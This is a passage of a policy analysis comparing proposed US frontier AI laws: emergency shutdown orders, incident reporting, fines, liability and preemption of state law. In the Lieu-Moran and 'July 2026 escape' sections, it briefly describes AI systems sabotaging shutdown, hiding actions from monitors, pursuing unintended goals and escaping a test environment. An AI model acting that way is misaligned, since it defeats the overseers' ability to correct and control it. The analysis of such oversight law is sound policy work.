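Section 8 of the July FRONTIER Act, in the text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to put the finding in writing, with the facts and the main reasons. An order could be narrow, such as one that closes the interface through which other companies' software uses the model but leaves the public chatbot online.

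The process starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination:

1. The Secretary gives the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect as soon as the company receives it.
2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner.
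4. Before it lapses, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and requires the full written finding. If the company has requested a hearing, the Secretary must decide that first. The Secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March and the company requests a hearing on 11 March, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide and until 15 April to issue a final order. A final order issued on 12 April would last until 11 July. The bill doesn't limit the number of renewals, so a model could stay offline for years if it remained an imminent danger.

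If the provisional order lapses before the Secretary issues a final one, the Secretary can't issue either kind of order on the same facts. A final order requires a provisional order in force, and a second provisional order requires materially different facts. A new office could easily miss that deadline during a crisis, and the company could then switch the model back on even if nothing about it had changed. Congress could fix this by keeping the provisional order in force until the Secretary decides.

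At the hearing, the Secretary must show the company the information behind the order and demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define that phrase, but federal contracting rules use it for information that supports a reasonable belief, a fairly low standard. The hearing officer may be someone the Secretary has chosen, so the company's first independent review would come from a court.

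Until there is a final order, courts can hear only constitutional claims. After that, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court must set a schedule within 10 days, and the company can appeal its decision to the D.C. Circuit. The order stays in force during the case unless the district court suspends it. The judge can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but not just because the judge assesses the risk differently.

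The company can also ask the Secretary to lift the order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it.

An order applies to modified copies of the model and, unless the Secretary decides otherwise, to later models trained largely on that model's outputs. A company therefore couldn't avoid an order by distilling the model into a smaller one and renaming it.

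### The only federal route

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction imposed on that ground by any other route would be unenforceable, and the company could sue to block it.

This would limit powers that the government has already used. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Under the July FRONTIER Act, the company could have such controls set aside if officials imposed them because they feared mass casualties. The clause probably wouldn't apply if officials were worried only that a foreign government might get the model.

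The clause would therefore give officials a reason to play down the danger. They could keep using export controls if they described a model as a trade or espionage problem, but would have to follow section 8 if they said it might kill thousands of people. The clause applies whenever catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the grounds, so a court could look past the stated reason, but arguing this in court could take weeks.

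Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticizes a different draft proposal, circulated by Anthropic, because it arguably makes a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. FRONTIER's exclusivity clause could have the same effect after a missed deadline, because the government would lose its section 8 power and couldn't use another law on the same ground.

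### The Lieu-Moran shutdown power

The text of the Lieu-Moran bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act after a "covered incident". There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator didn't intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
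- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The Secretary could then order the company to block certain accounts, end all access or shut the system down, in proportion to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied.

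The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says this power covers systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the Lieu-Moran bill requires an incident to have occurred first. If testers found that a model with no prior incident could design a nerve agent, the Secretary couldn't order a shutdown on that basis. FRONTIER could cover that case if the risk were imminent. However, the Lieu-Moran bill would let the government act on a much smaller harm, or on no harm at all if a model had hidden something from its monitors.

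The bill may not cover the July 2026 escape. All four kinds of incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Roll Call reported that OpenAI's model had broken out of its testing environment. The government could argue that the test ended when the model got out, but the company could answer that the whole episode was part of a test. Congress should add a sentence saying that an escape from a test environment counts as an incident.

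It is also unclear whether an order could cover unreleased models. To be covered, a company must offer the covered technology to others through a hosted service or similar interface and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The largest developers would meet that test with their existing products, but a company could argue that the order can't extend to a model it has never sold.

A company under a Lieu-Moran order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company can also go directly to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, which gives it quicker access to a court than FRONTIER does. However, the order has no expiry date, and the bill sets no conditions for lifting it.

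If Congress passed both bills, the exclusivity clause could undermine this power. Homeland Security would say it was responding to a past incident, and the company would say the department was really acting on an imminent catastrophic risk, which only Commerce could do. If the Lieu-Moran bill referred to section 8, this dispute would not arise, because FRONTIER makes an exception for laws that refer to it.

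### Halting powers in the other bills

Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue a halting order against a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. The Act requires no fixed number of deaths, so an order could cover a model that endangered 20 people, too few to meet FRONTIER's definition. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs promises both "targeted emergency authority" and due process.

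The revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act also give the government power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. Blocking a release won't help much once a model is in use, so a law passed after an incident would need to let officials withdraw a model they had already allowed onto the market.

The Romney bill ties its prohibition to the review before release, and nothing in the text expressly lets the office recall a model that is already on the market. Because the bill defines "deploy" to include providing access, the government could argue that a company deploys an online model again every day. But if the office discovered a danger months after clearing a model, it would have to make that argument during the emergency.

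The Hawley-Blumenthal bill provides no emergency order, although it mentions a more drastic remedy than any other bill. The text on Congress.wiki requires the Energy Department's program to develop options for managing artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", though the department could only propose nationalization. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* praises this provision as a sign that the sponsors take superintelligence seriously.

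### How soon the government would find out

The July FRONTIER Act requires every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the under secretary within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it has happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

The 24-hour deadline doesn't apply to notifying the Commerce Department, which could order a model offline. If a company learned at 9 a.m. on Monday that its model was interfering with a hospital's equipment, it might tell the police by Tuesday morning but not tell the department until Thursday. Requiring companies to send the 24-hour notice to both would be a simple improvement.

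Members of the public, including a developer's employees, could report incidents through the same confidential channel as companies. But the under secretary would have 180 days to create that channel, so it might not be ready for an incident soon after enactment.

The Lieu-Moran bill allows 15 days for a report, compared with three under FRONTIER. A rogue model could do a great deal of damage in two weeks, and Homeland Security can't order a shutdown until it has determined that an incident occurred. Officials would probably learn of a public event, such as a large cyberattack, without a report. The delay matters more when a model hides its actions and only the company's engineers notice.

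According to Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, the SAFE AI Act would also make incident reporting mandatory. A committee could combine the act's lower threshold for halting a model with FRONTIER's reporting deadlines.

### Fines and prison terms

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That averages about $185 million a day. The table compares the bills' daily fines with that figure.

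| Bill and violation | Fine per day | Share of Anthropic's daily revenue |
|---|---|---|
| July FRONTIER Act: failing to register | $10,000 | 0.005% |
| July FRONTIER Act: breaking reporting, safety plan or assessment rules | Up to $1 million | 0.5% |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill: not complying with the testing program | At least $1 million | 0.5% or more |
| Lieu-Moran bill: breaking shutdown-capability or reporting rules | Up to $2 million | 1.1% |
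| July FRONTIER Act: defying an emergency order | Up to $10 million | 5% |
| Lieu-Moran bill: defying a shutdown order | Up to $20 million | 11% |

FRONTIER's larger fines apply to each violation, so a company that broke three rules could pay three times as much. Even so, $1 million a day would be cheap for a company that wanted to keep an embarrassing incident secret during a product launch. The company might worry more about the public lawsuit needed to collect the fine.

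The fines for defying an order could also be too small. If an order covered a model that brought in half of Anthropic's revenue, obeying it would cost the company about $92 million a day in lost sales. The fine under FRONTIER would be at most $10 million a day per violation, so the company would lose less money by defying the order and paying the fine.

FRONTIER has stronger ways to make a company obey. Anyone who willfully violates an emergency order, or directs someone else to, could face up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. An executive who might accept a daily fine as a business cost would probably take prison more seriously. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction, which a court would have to grant on proof that someone had violated the order or was about to. The Lieu-Moran bill has no prison term, but Homeland Security could refer a case to the Attorney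 General for a civil suit.

These fines would be a heavier burden on small developers. For a company with $20 million in annual revenue, one day's fine of $1 million would take more than two weeks' revenue. Under FRONTIER, the court could impose less than the maximum. The figure in the Hawley-Blumenthal Senate bill is a minimum, so an honest mistake could bankrupt a small laboratory. The Lieu-Moran bill largely avoids this problem by covering only companies with at least $500 million in revenue from AI and by forgiving minor violations corrected within 30 days.

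### Who pays for the harm

Fines go to the government, so people injured by a model would need a separate right to compensation. The July FRONTIER Act doesn't give them that right against developers.

The bill does protect IVOs from most lawsuits. If a model that a licensed IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury, not for property damage, and only if they proved willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a law that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products.

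Some protection is defensible, because few organizations would assess frontier models if one mistake could expose them to billions of dollars in claims. But this liability shield would also protect a careless IVO, whose main remaining risk would be losing its license. Congress could instead cap an IVO's liability for negligence and require it to carry insurance.

Hashim and colleagues describe the SAFE AI Act's liability rules as ambitious, since developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Suppose a company's AI agent, asked to fix a software fault, breaks into a hospital's network on its own. The hospital has no contract with the developer, and under ordinary negligence law it would usually have to show that the developer had failed to take reasonable care. The Act could give it a more direct claim, especially if the final text doesn't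 require proof of carelessness.

It is less clear whether this would help victims of deliberate misuse. If a terrorist asked a model for help with a virus and the model complied, the developer could argue that the model did what its user intended. A committee would need to specify whose intention counts.

Sens. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers over defective designs, inadequate warnings or broken promises about what a system does. The Attorney General and state attorneys general could also sue. The bill isn't limited to frontier models, so it could cover a small chatbot that encouraged a teenager's self-harm. In the terrorist case, victims could argue that the model's weak safeguards were a design defect, although the developer would blame the terrorist.

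The Senate negotiators' draft includes a duty of care, according to Stan. Such a duty generally requires reasonable precautions against harm, but its practical effect would depend on whether victims could sue over a breach or only the government could.

Liability would encourage developers to be careful before an accident, and it could become the most important part of a law whose testing rules start 18 months after enactment. It wouldn't stop a model in the middle of an attack. It also works badly when the damages exceed a company's assets. If a court awarded $10 million for each of 5,000 deaths, the total would be $50 billion, far more than most AI developers could pay.

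### Why an order can't recall open weights

All these shutdown powers work best when a company runs the model on computers it controls. When a company publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without the company's help. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, which a user can download in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second.

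An emergency order could require the developer to remove its own download page. FRONTIER would also bind anyone who knew of the order and acted together with the developer, which might include a platform hosting the files on its behalf. But it would not bind someone who had downloaded the weights before the order and was acting independently, and many of the copies could be in other countries. Even if every American website complied, users could keep sharing the files directly with each other.

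The Lieu-Moran bill mostly doesn't address this problem, because it covers only companies that provide a hosted service or similar interface. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu bases his case for the bill on hacks by "advanced closed-weight models", which a company can switch off.

Under FRONTIER, a developer could publish its public report on a new or changed model together with the weights, so the report wouldn't give officials a chance to act first. To keep dangerous weights out of circulation, the government would have to act before they were published or stolen. A stolen copy would keep working even after the original company shut its model down.

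### Shutting down a model before a hearing

The main due-process objection is that an official could shut down a company's most valuable product before the company can defend itself. Under FRONTIER, a 45-day provisional order that stopped half of Anthropic's sales would cost it about $4.2 billion. If the Secretary turned out to be wrong, the bill would not entitle the company to compensation.

Lieu answers a version of this objection in an op-ed supporting the Lieu-Moran bill. Washington had already restricted access to AI models using a trade instrument not designed for the purpose, with no defined risk thresholds or intermediate options. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he wrote. With a statute, a company would at least know what could trigger an order and how to challenge it.

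That is a strong argument for having a procedure, and the Constitution doesn't always require a hearing first. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors stop dangerous surface mining immediately and hear the operator afterwards. But operators under that law could get a decision on temporary relief within five days. FRONTIER gives the Secretary 30 days to decide and keeps ordinary legal claims out of court until the order is final.

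Congress could allow the D.C. district court to review a provisional order after about 10 days. The order would stay in force unless a judge found it unjustified. The government could still stop a dangerous model at once, and a company could get an obviously mistaken order lifted before it lost another month of sales.

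## Whether federal law would override state AI laws

California, New York and Illinois already regulate frontier developers, and members of Congress disagree about whether a federal law should replace those rules. All three states require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. California generally gives developers 15 days to report, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Illinois also requires independent audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

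The disagreement has held up federal bills because a sponsor loses votes whether a bill includes preemption or leaves it out. The Institute for Law & AI reports that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption before Trahan agreed. The week they published their draft, an advocacy group was running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But a sponsor who leaves preemption out may lose the support of Republicans and companies that want a federal law mainly to get rid of the state ones. A national data privacy bill ran into the same problem in 2022. A House committee approved it 53 to 2, but it never reached the floor, partly because Californians objected that it would weaken their own law.

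### Four ways to treat state law

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also choose to displace more than that. Suppose a federal law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. One state allows only 24 hours, and it also has a law on children's use of chatbots. Congress has four main options:

- Broad freeze: The state can't enforce either law, even if no federal rule protects children from chatbots.
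- Narrow override: The state loses its 24-hour deadline but keeps its chatbot law.
- Federal minimum: The state keeps both laws, and companies there must report within 24 hours.
- Silence: The federal law doesn't mention state law. Both state laws probably survive, since a company can obey them and the federal law together, but a court could still find a conflict.

The Romney and Hawley-Blumenthal bills have no clause on state law. That leaves some uncertainty about whether they would override state AI laws, because the Supreme Court has decided similar cases both ways. In 2000 it blocked a lawsuit over a Honda without an airbag because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among safety devices. In 2009 it let a patient sue a drug company over an inadequate warning even though the Food and Drug Administration had approved the label.

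If the office created by the Romney bill approved a model and a state then banned it, the developer would cite the Honda case and the state would cite the drug case. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would probably cause fewer disputes, because the Energy Department wouldn't approve models.

### The 99 to 1 vote

Congress came closest to broadly blocking state AI laws in 2025, when the House put a ten-year moratorium on them in the budget bill. Supporters offered to shorten it to five years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. The opponents included state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. According to a document on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, the moratorium could let AI companies escape state child-protection laws and had no effect on the federal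 budget. The lack of a budget effect mattered because supporters were using the budget bill to avoid the Senate's 60-vote requirement.

The vote is weaker evidence against preemption than the margin suggests. Cruz had championed the moratorium but voted to remove it after the compromise collapsed. The moratorium also offered no federal safety rules to replace the state laws. A senator could reject a moratorium like that and still accept a narrow override in a bill with audits and emergency powers.

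The White House kept pushing for preemption. In November 2025 President Trump called for a single federal standard (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Supporters then tried to add the unpopular measure to the must-pass annual defense bill but gave up, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

On 11 December Trump ordered the White House science office to recommend legislation to override state laws that conflicted with the administration's AI policy. The White House published a draft framework the following March, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. An executive order can't override state laws without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Jung argues that overriding them will need a bipartisan compromise.

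### What each bill would displace

| Proposal | Approach | State frontier laws | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Broad freeze | Blocked, along with most other state AI laws | Ten years, later five |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Override of laws on model development | Mostly blocked | Three years unless Congress renews it |
| July FRONTIER Act | Narrow override of three kinds of duty | Mostly blocked | No end date |
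| Senate draft | Override, according to press reports | Unclear without a text | Unknown |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act, SAFE AI Act | Stronger state laws remain | Kept where stronger | Not applicable |
| Romney bill, Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Silence | Kept unless a court finds a conflict | Not applicable |

The June draft would block any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Trahan's office said this included a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and that the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws. Roll Call noted that the draft doesn't distinguish federalizing those laws from preempting them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt the three frontier laws but that laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots would remain.

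It isn't always clear whether a state law regulates AI development. If a state forbids chatbots to encourage self-harm, a company could comply by adding a filter after training. If the state instead requires the company to change how it trains the model, the federal override might apply, even though both laws aim to protect teenagers. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this distinction to be hard to make.

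The July FRONTIER Act avoids much of that problem. Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) would override state rules on disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting only where they concern catastrophic risk. States would keep their general laws, their rules for companies and people who use AI, their child-protection laws and control over their own purchases. California's training-data law would probably survive, because its disclosures aren't mainly about catastrophic risk.

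The July version is harsher in one respect, because its override (section 9) has no end date, while the June draft's would expire after three years. If the federal rules turned out to be too weak, states would have to persuade Congress to change the law.

Section 9 also has no start date, so it would apply as soon as the President signed the bill. The under secretary could take 180 days to open the federal reporting channel, and until then a developer could have no duty to report to California and no federal channel to use instead. That gap would be especially bad in a law passed because of an incident. Congress could close it by delaying the override until the federal rules and reporting channel are in operation.

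The wording also leaves courts to decide whether Section 9 covers state laws already in effect. It bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three subjects. California could argue that the obligations in its law aren't new, because they took effect in January 2026. But the sponsors plainly meant to cover them, since the summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws.

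The bill also leaves unclear whether a state could set its own safety standard. Suppose a state banned the sale of any model that gave usable instructions for making a virus. Section 9 doesn't clearly block such a ban, because it isn't a rule about disclosure, auditing or reporting. But the bill protects state rules on deployment only if they impose no substantive obligations on developers over training, evaluation or release. A developer would argue that Congress meant to keep states out of such decisions altogether.

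States would keep a role in enforcement. A state attorney general who opted in could sue the largest developers for violating the assessment rules and collect the federal fine. But the state would have to wait if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations, even if the state had sued first. The state could resume its case only if a court dismissed the federal one without a binding resolution on the merits. An administration that wanted to protect a company might file its own case and settle cheaply, although a judge might not let the settlement end the state's case.

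The reported Senate draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan. The override could be as narrow as section 9 or close to a freeze on state AI laws, and its scope could determine how many Democrats support the draft.

By contrast, none of the three newest bills would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The SAFE AI Act's sponsors describe their proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", and its Republican sponsor says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Trahan has changed her position the most. In June she proposed overriding state laws for three years, but her revised FRONTIER Act, whose summary she released on 19 November, would not override them, according to Targeted News Service.

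A federal minimum can still lead to disputes over which law is stronger. If federal law required a full audit every year and a state required a narrower one every six months, neither would be stronger in every respect. The simplest answer would be to require companies to do both, but that would create some of the duplication they complain about.

### One market and one expert regulator

The sponsors of the July bill say it would create a uniform national standard and prevent "a patchwork of state regulations", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Companies often make the same argument. Developers usually train a model once and offer it nationwide, so they can't easily make a different version for each state.

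The patchwork of state frontier safety laws is small so far. Only three states have such laws, and their basic requirements are similar. A company could meet all three reporting deadlines by sending every report within 72 hours, or sooner if lives were in danger. The burden on companies would grow if 30 states passed laws with different forms, definitions and audits. It may already be heavier for AI used in hiring or health care, but section 9 of the July bill would not override most of those laws. The patchwork argument therefore supports a much broader override than the bill contains.

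A better argument for an override is that people should have a say in the laws that affect them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California, so a law passed in Sacramento can affect products people use in every state. Voters in Texas had no say in that law. Congress represents both states, so it has a better claim to set a national rule, but that doesn't show that the rule should stop states from setting stricter ones.

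A single expert regulator would help most with testing. Few people know how to test whether a model can help build a weapon, so fifty state offices couldn't all hire them, and federal agencies can give testers classified information. But the July bill gives its new office no budget, and CAISI's budget is small. And the three state laws depend mainly on companies' own reports, which state officials can read without a test laboratory. The federal government could do the testing and let states keep their reporting rules.

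Companies face conflicting duties only when they can't obey one rule without breaking another. The Future of Privacy Forum compared the state laws with the June draft and didn't identify such a case. Most of the differences it listed are in deadlines, penalties and definitions. A conflict could arise in an emergency if a state required a company to publish details of a dangerous flaw while federal officials ordered it to keep them secret. Congress could deal with that by overriding state law only where a company can't comply with both state and federal law.

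### Would people lose protection?

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the June draft's override of state laws a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor into a ceiling, Roll Call reported. He argues that state lawmakers have been a backstop while Congress stalled. The record on frontier models supports this view, since three states have acted and Congress has passed nothing. States also tried ideas that federal drafters later used. Much of the June draft closely tracks the state laws, and *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, says the draft would "elevate" leading state rules to national standards.

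The July bill would not necessarily lower protection today. It would shorten California's usual reporting deadline to 72 hours and provide for IVO assessments and emergency orders. Fines are harder to compare. Under the July bill's daily fines, a ten-day violation could cost up to $10 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for later violations, but all three states' laws are unclear about how to count a violation that lasts for days.

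The July bill is weaker on whistleblower protection than the June draft, which would have banned retaliation against AI employees who report violations of federal AI law. The bill has no such ban, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* argues that it gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because section 9 covers disclosures and reports by developers, not by their employees. Congress could add a sentence to make that certain.

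The best argument against section 9 is that it would prevent California from adding an auditing or disclosure duty if an incident revealed a danger that the federal rules had missed. The state would have to wait for Congress. If federal law set only a minimum, the state could act immediately. An override that expired after three years would at least force Congress to reconsider.

### Would a crisis settle the dispute?

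The incidents of summer 2026, though only a small test, increased demand for a federal law without bringing the two sides much closer on whether it should override state laws. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported on 15 September that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. The next day, advocacy groups told Senate leaders in a letter published by ARI not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". Yet the Senate negotiators' draft, reported the same week, would override state AI laws.

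A worse incident would increase both the opposition to a federal override of state AI laws and the demand for one. Voters would be angry at any member who seemed to weaken a safety law. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* reports an advocacy group's poll in which 56% of Obernolte's constituents and 63% of Trahan's already opposed the sponsors' efforts to weaken state AI laws. The question's wording probably raised those numbers, since few people like the idea of weakening a safety law. But many states would respond to a disaster with laws of their own, and companies would then want a national rule even more.

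The 2008 financial crisis suggests that whether Congress overrides state AI laws after a disaster would depend partly on who was blamed. In 2004 a federal bank regulator blocked many state lending laws from applying to national banks. After the crash, critics argued that this had removed a check on bad mortgages, and in 2010 Congress made it harder for the regulator to override state law. After an AI disaster, Congress could similarly protect state laws if a state had seen the danger first, or override them if state officials had received a warning and failed to understand it.

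Congress took almost two years to pass that banking law, and it would have less time if a dangerous model were still running. A short bill covering only reporting and emergency orders could omit any provision on state law, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill does. That would be the quickest way around the dispute, but supporters of an override would have reason to object, because they would have less to offer in exchange for preemption once Congress had passed the most urgent measures without it.

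## AI bills that have passed a committee vote

Several AI bills have been through a markup, where members normally work through disputes such as preemption, but none of the main frontier bills has. The wording of the marked-up bills is therefore more settled, and members already know who objected to what. After an incident, party leaders might turn to one of these bills first.

### The Senate Commerce Committee in July 2024

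On 31 July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee considered 33 bills, according to DLA Piper (2024). *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (Mintz, 2024) lists ten AI bills that the committee passed.

The best known was the Future of AI Innovation Act, from Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who then chaired the committee. It would have written the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, into law. The committee's version would have given NIST 90 days to establish the institute and 180 days to form a consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups to support it. The institute would have assessed AI systems, written security guidance for people who train models and worked on testing methods with allied countries.

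The institute could assess a system only from public information or material that a company volunteered, and the bill gave it no new enforcement power. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill that week, according to the newsletter Transformer. This carried little risk for them, since they could decline any test.

The committee also passed the VET AI Act, which would have told NIST to write guidelines for outside evaluators of AI systems. The July FRONTIER Act, which came two years later, also covers outside assessment but would make it compulsory for large developers. The CREATE AI Act would have made permanent the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that gives researchers computing power, data and software they could not otherwise afford.

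CREATE AI was the only one of these bills to get a roll call vote, which it won 19 to 7 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The others passed by voice vote, which doesn't record how each member voted, so later sponsors have to guess who would support the bill again.

### An amendment that Democrats meant to remove

Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, called the existential dangers of AI theoretical and said legislation should be "incremental and targeted", Transformer reported. DLA Piper describes two of his failed amendments. One would have removed the AI Safety Institute from the bill, and the other would have stopped the President from regulating AI without explicit permission from Congress.

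Another Cruz amendment passed. It required the President to forbid federal agencies from promoting any of 13 ideas within seven days of enactment. These included the ideas that developers should design AI "in an equitable way" to prevent unequal effects on protected groups, or assess those effects before release. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had also criticized the Senate roadmap, said the amendment would gut President Biden's AI order and "any future action by the federal govt on AI" (IT Brew, 2024).

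That was probably too strong, because the amendment still let agencies test for dangers such as weapons or cyberattacks. But it would have brought a bitter argument about race and sex into the debate over a testing bill.

Democrats on the committee disliked the amendment but accepted it. A spokesperson told FedScoop that Cantwell did so to avoid a delay, "knowing there will be many opportunities to fix the legislation". No such opportunity came, and the amendment was still in the text when the bill reached the Senate calendar that December. If leaders had needed to pass a testing law quickly that winter, they would have had to either keep the amendment or reopen the dispute over it.

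### Binding duties in the Thune-Klobuchar bill

The AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, by John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, passed committee the same day. Thune said it would set "basic rules of the road" (Office of Senator John Thune, *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee*, 2024). Unlike the Cantwell-Young bill, it included binding duties for companies, with fines for breaking them.

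The version published by the US Congress sorts AI systems by use. A high-impact system makes decisions about people's access to housing, jobs, credit, education, health care, insurance, or government services. A critical-impact system helps run infrastructure such as the power grid, collects biometric data without consent, or informs criminal justice decisions. To fall into either category, a system's use must also pose a significant risk to safety or violate constitutional rights.

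Organizations that deploy high-impact systems would have had to send the Commerce Department a transparency report before deployment and every year afterwards. For critical-impact systems, the steps were:

1. The organization assesses the system's risks at least 30 days before deploying it, and again at least every two years.
2. It sends Commerce a report within 90 days of finishing each assessment.
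3. Once Commerce has issued testing standards, the organization certifies that its system meets them.

An electricity company that finished its assessment on 1 June and switched on a grid-balancing system on 1 July could wait until 30 August to send the report. The government might therefore not read about the risks until two months after the system went live. Even then, under the bill, Commerce "may not prohibit" a release on the basis of its review.

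Commerce could ban an organization from deploying these systems only if the organization broke the law intentionally. Otherwise the penalty was a fine of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the AI product, whichever was greater. A $2 million system could therefore bring a $4 million fine, which is small for a large technology company but could hurt a regional utility.

The certification rules would also have started slowly. Commerce would have had a year to submit a plan and couldn't have issued standards before then. Each standard would normally have taken effect at least 180 days after Commerce issued it. If Commerce had used the full year, the first standard would have taken effect about 18 months after enactment, roughly when most of the SAFE AI Act's requirements would begin. Commerce could have set an earlier effective date for good cause, and a serious incident would probably have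 qualified.

The larger difficulty for frontier models is that the bill's coverage depends on how a system is used. The bill would not have covered a model that escaped during testing, because nobody would have deployed it yet for one of the listed decisions. If a utility later used the same model to run a power station, the main duties would have fallen on the utility. The developer would only have had to give the utility information, such as the model's known risks.

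### Nine House bills and a short calendar

The House Science Committee marked up nine AI bills on 11 September 2024. Hendrix (2024), in *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*, described them as mainly about trustworthy development, research and standards. The bills included a House version of the CREATE AI Act and a bill for AI education programs at the National Science Foundation. Axios (2024) took the markup as a sign that lawmakers wanted to act on AI that year.

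The Senate Commerce Committee had planned to take up the Cantwell-Young bill and the CREATE AI Act in May but pulled them from the agenda, according to DLA Piper. It eventually approved them days before the August recess and three months before an election. Mintz thought the bills were unlikely to pass on their own and guessed that Chuck Schumer, who controlled the Senate's schedule, hoped to attach them to a must-pass bill at the end of the year.

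In October 2024, more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to establish the AI Safety Institute in law before the end of the year. But Republicans won the Senate in November, so members who disliked the bill could wait for the next Congress, when they would write the text. Cruz was also about to become chair of the committee.

Cantwell formally reported the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024 to the Senate on 18 December, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. That was 140 days after the committee's vote and 16 days before the Congress ended. FastDemocracy gives the same date for the Thune-Klobuchar bill, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024, and neither bill got a floor vote.

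The bills failed because they ran out of time, not because a majority rejected them. An emergency could have given them that time, since leaders can make room on the calendar for a bill they urgently want. It would not have settled the argument over Cruz's amendment as easily.

### The House Science Committee in June 2026

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved ten more AI bills, and this time it recorded every final vote. Eight votes were unanimous and two had one member opposed, according to the committee's Republicans.

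The most important bill to pass a committee vote was Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, which passed 29 to 0. It would establish CAISI in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Congress had first considered putting CAISI into law two years earlier. In his opening statement, the committee's chair, Brian Babin, presented the bill as support for President Trump's AI Action Plan, so a veto is less likely than it would be for a bill with licensing or audits.

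The committee approved three amendments that widened the center's work:

- Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, added standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves.
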